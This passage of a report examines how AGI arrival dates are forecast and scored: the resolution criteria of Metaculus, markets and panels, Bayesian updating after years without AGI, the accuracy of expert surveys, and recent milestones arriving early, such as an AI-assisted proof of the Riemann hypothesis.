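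| Technical skill | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

A single system has to pass all four tests in its column. To rule out a bundle of four separate programs, the early version of the weakly general question also requires the system to be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress in the game.

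In July 2026, the median forecast date was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. The forecast for general AI therefore gave a 25% chance by March 2028. Scaling that up in proportion to the time from July 2026 gives 50% by late 2029 and 75% by 2031, about one year and five years earlier than the forecast.

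Passing a clearly defined set of tests is a different event from building AGI, so a date forecast for the tests can be too early for AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that a list of tests is narrower than most ideas of AGI and therefore easier to satisfy, which probably makes Metaculus dates earlier than survey dates. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that the system that passes the "general" tests will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. With only seven traders, that figure is very weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

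The date can also be too late, because the system must pass even the hardest test. If each of four tests had an independent 80% chance of being within reach by some year, the chance for all four would be 41%. An AI that did all the world's office work would not count as "general" until it could also direct a robot to build the model car. A judge in a Turing test may also expose a very capable AI by asking for something its makers have told it to refuse. Both Metaculus questions depend on the Turing test, although IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes it as defunct and calls for a new one.

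Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for general AI moved about two years and seven months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved only six weeks. One likely reason is that the easier question now depends less on what AI can do than on when somebody will run its somewhat dated tests on a single system and publish the results.

Written criteria still require judgement. In the early version of the question on weakly general AI, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote on any dispute about whether a system has passed, and the majority decides.

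### Bets on distant questions

Once criteria exist, people can bet on whether they will be met, and the market price can be read as a probability backed by money. Such prices are good evidence about next month's events but much weaker evidence about events in 2045.

The price of a long-term bet can stay wrong because traders have to wait years to profit from correcting it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 at the end of 2045 if AGI exists by then costs 50 cents, and a well-informed trader thinks the true chance is 60%. Buying it gives an expected profit of 20%, but over 19 years that is less than 1% a year. The trader would do better with a savings account, so the price can stay ten percentage points too low. If the contract paid out in one month, the expected profit would be 20% in a month, and traders would soon correct the price.

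Few people trade on distant questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that a wealthy trader can easily move the price in these thin markets, and that people with a stake in AI companies may have a reason to do so. They add that those who bet on AI may be technologists whose views differ from those of a more representative group.

Metaculus awards points, so forecasters do not have to lock up money, but they still have to wait for a question to resolve. The question on weakly general AI is scheduled to end on 1 January 2200. On Manifold, 23 traders gave an expected date of 2036 for general AI. That is years later than the Metaculus median, but part of the difference may arise because Manifold's figure is a mean.

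### Panel votes

A forecasting organization can ask people to judge whether a milestone has been reached instead of writing a test for software to pass. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its LEAP question about AGI, which depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. Panelists can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question, and the question will have a result even if they never agree on a test.

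A vote can also narrow the distribution. Suppose the panel splits evenly among the three definitions from the earlier example, and each panelist votes "yes" as soon as an AI meets their own. A majority forms when an AI meets the middle definition, because two-thirds of the panel have then voted "yes". The 80% interval for the vote is 2028 to 2035, compared with 2027 to about 2050 for the average of the three curves.

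But the date now depends on who sits on the panel. If the share of members using the strict definition grew from a third to just over half, the median date of the vote would jump from 2031 to 2045, with no change in technology. An expert answering the question in 2026 therefore has to forecast progress in AI, the future membership of the panel and the members' standards. Those standards could rise as people get used to capable AI, or fall as they grow more impressed by it.

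The institute limits this problem by giving the panel a written definition, with a 90th-percentile professional as the standard to beat. But a footnote to the institute's announcement uses a different standard, describing the AGI question as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panelist who applied the footnote could vote "no" on a system that met the main definition.

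### Measurable stand-ins

Forecasters can also replace AGI with a milestone that is easier to observe and should arrive at about the same time or earlier. METR's time horizon is one candidate. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR can measure performance on such tasks directly, so forecasters will know when an AI reaches the milestone.

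Other stand-ins, such as the Automated Coder, are defined by whether a company would prefer AI to its human staff. Lifland and colleagues similarly define their Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A company facing this choice has strong commercial reasons to judge the AI correctly, and its judgement covers everything that matters in the job, including skills that no test measures.

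No company has to choose between its staff and its AI, because it can keep both. Outsiders therefore have to guess which it would rather keep, and its managers may not know either. As a stand-in for AGI, this preference is closer to what forecasters care about than a test score, but it is harder to observe.

Sarma and colleagues mention a stand-in at the other extreme, the amount of computing used to train a model. A regulator can fairly easily administer a threshold based on this amount, though companies may keep the figure secret. But the same amount of computing can produce models of very different ability, and companies can design models to stay just under the threshold.

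Any stand-in also leaves the forecaster with a second forecast to make. If the stand-in arrives at time S and AGI follows after a lag L, then

T = S + L,

and the uncertainty about L can be larger than the uncertainty about S. Metaculus users have estimated a lag of this kind, from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Their median was 28 months, but the middle half of their distribution ran from 8 months to 117. Even if weakly general AI were certain to arrive on its median date in September 2027, superintelligence would have a median date of January 2030 and a middle range from May 2028 to June 2037. Knowing the date of the stand-in exactly would still leave a nine-year range.

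### Crisp tests and what they miss

Toby Ord deliberately used no crisp test in his 2026 forecast of when AI will be able to change civilization dramatically. He gave alternative examples of that point: AI could take over from humanity if misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over, just as they have argued about whether AGI exists. The reader wanted measurable, uncontroversial milestones.

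Ord agreed that his definition was vague but knew of no precise one that served the same purpose. He forecasts transformative AI to find the deadline by which work on AI, such as solving the alignment problem, must have had its effect. If he instead forecast when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline. The first forecast would also depend heavily on the last 1% of jobs, which have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. People may reserve some of those jobs for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

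He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and take photographs above it. On the way up, the haze thickens so gradually that they cannot say when they entered. The idea of the cloud was useful for planning, but it becomes less useful as they approach its edge.

The comparison with entering a cloud is fair if the cloud's blurred edge is thin relative to the distance to it. When most forecasters expected AGI around 2060, a few years of disagreement about the exact date would hardly have mattered. For someone who expects AGI in 2027, the same disagreement is as long as the remaining wait. In the example with medians of 2027, 2031 and 2045, the edge is 18 years wide, which is too wide for "roughly when we enter the cloud" to be a useful answer.

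Ord and the reader want a forecast for different purposes. A person deciding when to finish a research project needs the date of the event that would make the project useless, however hard that event is to define, while someone comparing forecasters' records needs an event that everyone can recognize. A forecaster can give both forecasts, as long as the one for the recognizable event comes with an estimate of the time between the two events.

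### Whether AGI has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published in *Nature* in February, argued that current AI already counts as generally intelligent. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist wrote it.

Their argument begins with the assumption that humans have general intelligence, although people differ in what they can do. A fair standard therefore cannot require AI to do everything or to surpass everyone. Nor do people use a single decisive test to recognize general intelligence in one another. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use instead:

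1. basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test measures;
2. gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
3. revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve.

They find that leading language models already meet the first two levels. They do not require the third, because most people never reach it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They accuse sceptics who always predict failure just beyond what AI has achieved so far of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", a phrase included in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of extracts from the commentary.

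One philosopher replied that human-level intelligence is a set of related abilities, not a single thing that a system has or lacks. On this view, the answer to the question in the commentary's title is yes in one sense and no in another. In *A Definition of AGI*, for example, GPT-5 did well on several abilities but scored zero for long-term memory storage. Chen and colleagues could answer that a person who cannot form new memories is still intelligent, but such a person could not do most jobs.

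Chen and colleagues' standard is much easier to meet than LEAP's, which covers whole occupations. Someone could therefore accept both Chen and colleagues' conclusion and the LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050 without contradiction. Sceptics can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts if they change the standard after each success, but not if they wrote down a stricter standard beforehand and have kept to it.

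If the loose definition in the table of three definitions were already met, its probability would be 100% from the start. The average across the three would then start at 33% instead of zero and reach 35% by the end of 2027, but its median would still be 2031. A forecaster could announce 2031 while assigning a one-third probability to the milestone having already been reached.

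## What passing years and early arrivals show about a forecast

When a year ends without any AI meeting a forecaster's definition of AGI, the probability that the forecaster had put on that year belongs to later years or to "never".

### A year without AGI

The hazard rate is the result of this update for a single year. More generally, if AGI has not arrived by the end of year a, the chance that it arrives by a later year b is

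P(by b | not by a) = (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a)).

Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 70% by 2050. If 2030 ends without AGI, 70 points of the original probability remain, and 20 of them fall in the years 2031 to 2035. The chance of AGI by 2035 is then 20/70, or 29%, and the chance by 2050 is 40/70, or 57%. The new median is the year in which the original forecast reaches 65%, which is the 30 points already ruled out plus half of the remaining 70. If the original forecast rises evenly between 2035 and 2050, that year is about 2046. The median has moved 11 years later in four years, although the forecaster has only ruled out the years that passed.

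The 2026 forecast already implied that the chance of AGI by 2035 would fall from 50% to 29% if AGI had not arrived by 2030. The forecaster saw a 30% chance that AGI would arrive by 2030, which would raise the chance of AGI by 2035 to 100%, and a 70% chance that it would not, which would lower it to 28.6%. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 28.6%, or 50%. So the forecaster expected no change on average in the chance of AGI by 2035, but could still predict that the median date would probably move later by 2030, with a 30% chance that AGI would already have arrived and there would be no date to forecast.

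A reader who had scaled up "30% by 2030" would have put the median in 2033 and certainty in early 2040. If 2030 ends without AGI, the same update moves that reader's median by only two years, to 2035, because all the remaining probability must fall before early 2040. The reader now expects to wait less than five years, while the forecaster expects to wait about 16.

### "Always 20 years away"

People often complain that AI forecasters always put AGI 20 years away. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander discusses a 30-year version, known as Platt's law after Charles Platt. Alexander suggests that 30 years is a comfortable answer for someone with no real opinion, because it is too far off for anyone to ask which line of research will produce AGI but near enough to interest the audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

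Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for such a pattern in 2012, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They collected 95 dated predictions and found that the most common ones put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that result to a misread column in the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The 15-to-25-year pattern does not depend on that column.

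Even consistent forecasters can produce a pattern like this, though it looks damning. The table shows four of the earlier curves that give AGI a 20% chance within five years, as they would stand after ten years without AGI.

| Hazard | Median wait at the start | Median wait after ten years | Median date moves later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising in proportion to time | 8.8 years | 3.3 years | 4.5 years |
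| Simple proportion | 12.5 years | 7.5 years | 5 years |
| Constant | 15.5 years | 15.5 years | 10 years |
| Falling, 1/(20 + t) | 20 years | 30 years | 20 years |

The median date recedes in every row, at a rate that depends on the hazard. With a constant hazard, the median date is always 15.5 years away. With Laplace's rule, the median wait is about as long as the research so far, so the date recedes by two years every year. If research is counted from 1956, the rule would have given a median date of 1997 at the end of 1976 and would give 2097 today. A receding date therefore doesn't by itself prove that a forecast was wrong.

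Years without AGI count against a repeated forecast of "about 20 years", but how much depends on the probabilities behind it. A constant hazard with a median wait of 20 years gives only a 9% chance of 70 years without AGI, so anyone who has held that view since 1956 now has reason to doubt it. Someone who said "90% within 20 years" in 1966, 1986 and 2006 has done far worse, because three such failures in a row had a one in a thousand chance. Both could have told a journalist "about 20 years" every time, so a reader needs their probabilities to judge them.

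Recent forecasts do not fit the complaint. Portfolio notes that in the AI Impacts surveys, the median wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years without HLMI could only have moved the forecast date later, so respondents must have been reacting to something else, presumably the progress they saw. Sarma and colleagues find that forecast dates have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent, but the methods may be less independent than they seem, since the people using them all read the same news.

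On narrower tasks, Platt's law is about half right. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys on 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and found that the typical median date had moved three years later in six years. He places this halfway between forecasters keeping the same date and forecasters always naming a date the same number of years away. But keeping the same date would be a mistake as years pass without the milestone arriving. Under simple proportion, for example, the median moves later by half the time that passes, which is three years in six.

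Some of the movement was plainly wrong, however. In 2016, respondents named 2019 as the year AI would beat top human poker players, and it did so that year. The researchers kept the question in 2022 to keep the surveys comparable, and the new respondents named 2027. Years of failure could not justify the later date, because AI had already succeeded.

A forecast date that moves back and forth is also more suspicious than one that moves steadily later. On Metaculus, the forecast for weakly general AI began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3. According to Alexander, users then added back about 15 years for almost no reason, before the date dropped sharply in April 2022. Much of that drop followed a Google paper confirming a trend that many users had already expected to continue.

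### How to score a date

A forecaster's score on a timing question depends on the probability they gave to what happened. If the event comes in 2032, that is the probability they gave to 2032. If it has not come by the end of 2032, that is the probability they gave to it coming later or never.

The forecast that opened this report and its simple-proportion version both leave an 80% chance of no AGI by the end of 2031, so five years without AGI would not favor either. If AGI arrives in 2032, the original forecast does better, because it gave that year a 7% chance and simple proportion gave it 4%. If AGI arrives in 2040, simple proportion does better, with 4% against 1%. An arrival in 2060 would refute simple proportion, which gave that year no chance.

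Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 1%, and the event happened. The evidence favors the first forecaster by ten to one, so a reader who had trusted the second twice as much should now favor the first by five to one. If the event had not happened, the evidence would have favored the second forecaster by 99% to 90%, or only 1.1 to one. It would take about 24 such non-events to cancel out the one event. Over many independent questions, each forecaster's probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add.

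A missed median is much weaker evidence. Someone who gave an event a 50% chance by 2025 also gave a 50% chance that it would not happen by then, so its absence shifts the odds by only a factor of two, even toward a rival who was certain that it would not happen. The 2016 survey respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and its absence at the end of that year is even weaker evidence against them, because they had given that outcome 90%.

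Scores on other questions give some idea of how hard AI is to forecast. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat Laplace's rule on both sets, but by less on AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25). AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the site may ask harder questions about it.

### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

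When Alexander scored the 2016 survey in June 2023, the 352 experts' forecasts looked remarkably good. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. The only result outside their 90% intervals was that AI had still not beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*.

The 2022 survey's forecasts looked very inaccurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than respondents had expected, and none arrived late. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away. The order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

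The count of nine early milestones and none late exaggerates the failure. The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. A better measure is that the respondents' answers implied less than a 10% chance of eight of the nine arriving so soon. A well-calibrated group should see about three such surprises at most among 32 milestones. Eight is too many, though a single product caused most of them and several others had happened before anyone filled in the questionnaire.

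Alexander suspects that respondents used much the same method in both years, naming a few years for tasks that sounded easy and five to ten for those that sounded harder. If AI reaches a milestone in 2023, a forecast of "seven years" is right if made in 2016 but six years too late if made in 2022. The first survey's good score may therefore have been partly luck, and a good score over a single period is weak evidence that the method works.

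### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was 27 years, or about 2050. According to Todd, respondents to the December 2024 survey gave a later date, about 2054. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. Todd dates AI's first solution of a Millennium problem to September 2026, two months earlier.

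A 27-year median doesn't show how surprised the 2023 respondents should be. Simple proportion converts it to a 6% chance within three years, and a constant hazard converts it to 7%. Either figure makes the event unlikely but far from unthinkable. The event is also the most spectacular of the survey's 39 tasks, and anyone who looks back over that many forecasts for the biggest surprise will find a large one.

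LEAP's panelists gave probabilities for much the same event. LEAP (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Only the last figure appears in the abstract of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). A reader who scaled that 60% down in proportion to time would have got 9% by 2027 and 21% by 2030, each within one percentage point of the panel's answer. Simple proportion described the shape of this forecast well, but the forecast was too low throughout its first two years, and a better curve would not have corrected that.

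Todd, who was on the panel, gave 7% by December 2027 and calls this "woefully off". The median expert gave 10%, so Todd's score is only slightly worse, by a ratio of 1.4 to one. Someone who had said 50% would beat the median expert by five to one. Todd names Eric Schmidt as one of the few who predicted such a result, in July 2025. But with enough people making predictions, somebody will be right by luck, so judging Schmidt's skill also requires looking at his other forecasts.

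In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster says that this question did not feel harder to forecast than the rest, but that only people's accuracy can show whether it was.

Whether the Riemann proof counts as a success depends on the resolution criteria. It meets LEAP's, because substantial assistance is enough. Grace and colleagues required the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", but Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude took the lead near the end. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. A forecaster with the same opinion about what AI can do could have been badly wrong on LEAP's question and still do well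 on Metaculus'.

### Eighteen months of other forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Most people had expected too little, but by very different amounts.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
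| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests, so the typical forecaster was further off. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

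Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He had also treated test scores as if they rose by equal numbers of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The saver in the earlier example made the same mistake by counting dollars instead of factors of ten. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found his later forecasts more accurate.

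On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking LEAP's panelists how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR's time horizon. The best result at that point was 1.5 hours. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

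Todd chose which forecasts to review, so they are not a random sample. Several of them concern closely related abilities, so if scores on two programming tests rise together, underestimating both does not count as two independent failures. Still, nearly all the misses were in the same direction.

### How far AGI dates should move

One milestone's early arrival does not justify shortening every forecast by the same factor. The mathematics milestone took about three years instead of 27, a ratio of nine. Dividing the same survey's 24-year wait for HLMI by nine gives 2.7 years, or mid-2026. That date has passed, and machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people. Applying one ratio to all milestones is also a form of simple proportion, and it fails for a similar reason, because progress may not continue at the same pace.

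A better reason to move AGI dates earlier is that the errors may have a common cause. Someone who underestimates how long fast progress will last, or who assumes linear growth where growth compounds, will make the same mistake about AGI. The mathematics results also greatly weaken the argument that AGI will come late because original insight is far off. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, but AI crossed it quickly.

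The case against large revisions is that AI tends to master measurable tasks first. Developers can train an AI on millions of attempts when a computer can check the answers, as it can for a proof or a program. Few jobs consist only of such tasks. The record of resolved forecasts is also biased toward these tasks, because forecasters can record an early arrival only on a task they can measure. Todd's results fit this explanation fairly well. The errors were largest in mathematics and programming, smaller for revenue and use at work, and absent for GDP and employment. But economic effects lag capability, sometimes by years, so their absence is weak evidence about what AI can do.

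Suppose a forecaster considers the two explanations equally likely, and gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035 if a common cause is at work and a 30% chance if AI is simply solving measurable tasks first. The overall chance is then 50%. Suppose also that an AI solution to a Millennium problem by 2026 had a 30% chance under the first explanation and 10% under the second. Once it happens, the first explanation becomes three times as likely as the second, and the chance of AGI by 2035 rises to 60%. If the chances of a solution had been 15% and 10%, it would rise only to 54%. A second famous theorem a month later, from a similar model, would add very little, because after the first it would be expected under both explanations.

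Forecasters do not always keep their AGI dates in line with their views on particular tasks. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median dates for 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. LEAP's panelists revised their forecasts more cautiously. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. Three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within a point of their first answer.

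Early results on tasks that are physical or hard to check would distinguish between the two explanations better than more proofs of theorems would. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in about 2040. If a robot does it in 2028, the idea that only measurable tasks arrive early will be much harder to defend. If robots still can't do it in 2035, while AI has proved thousands of theorems, the forecasters who kept their AGI dates late will have been right to treat mathematics as a special case.
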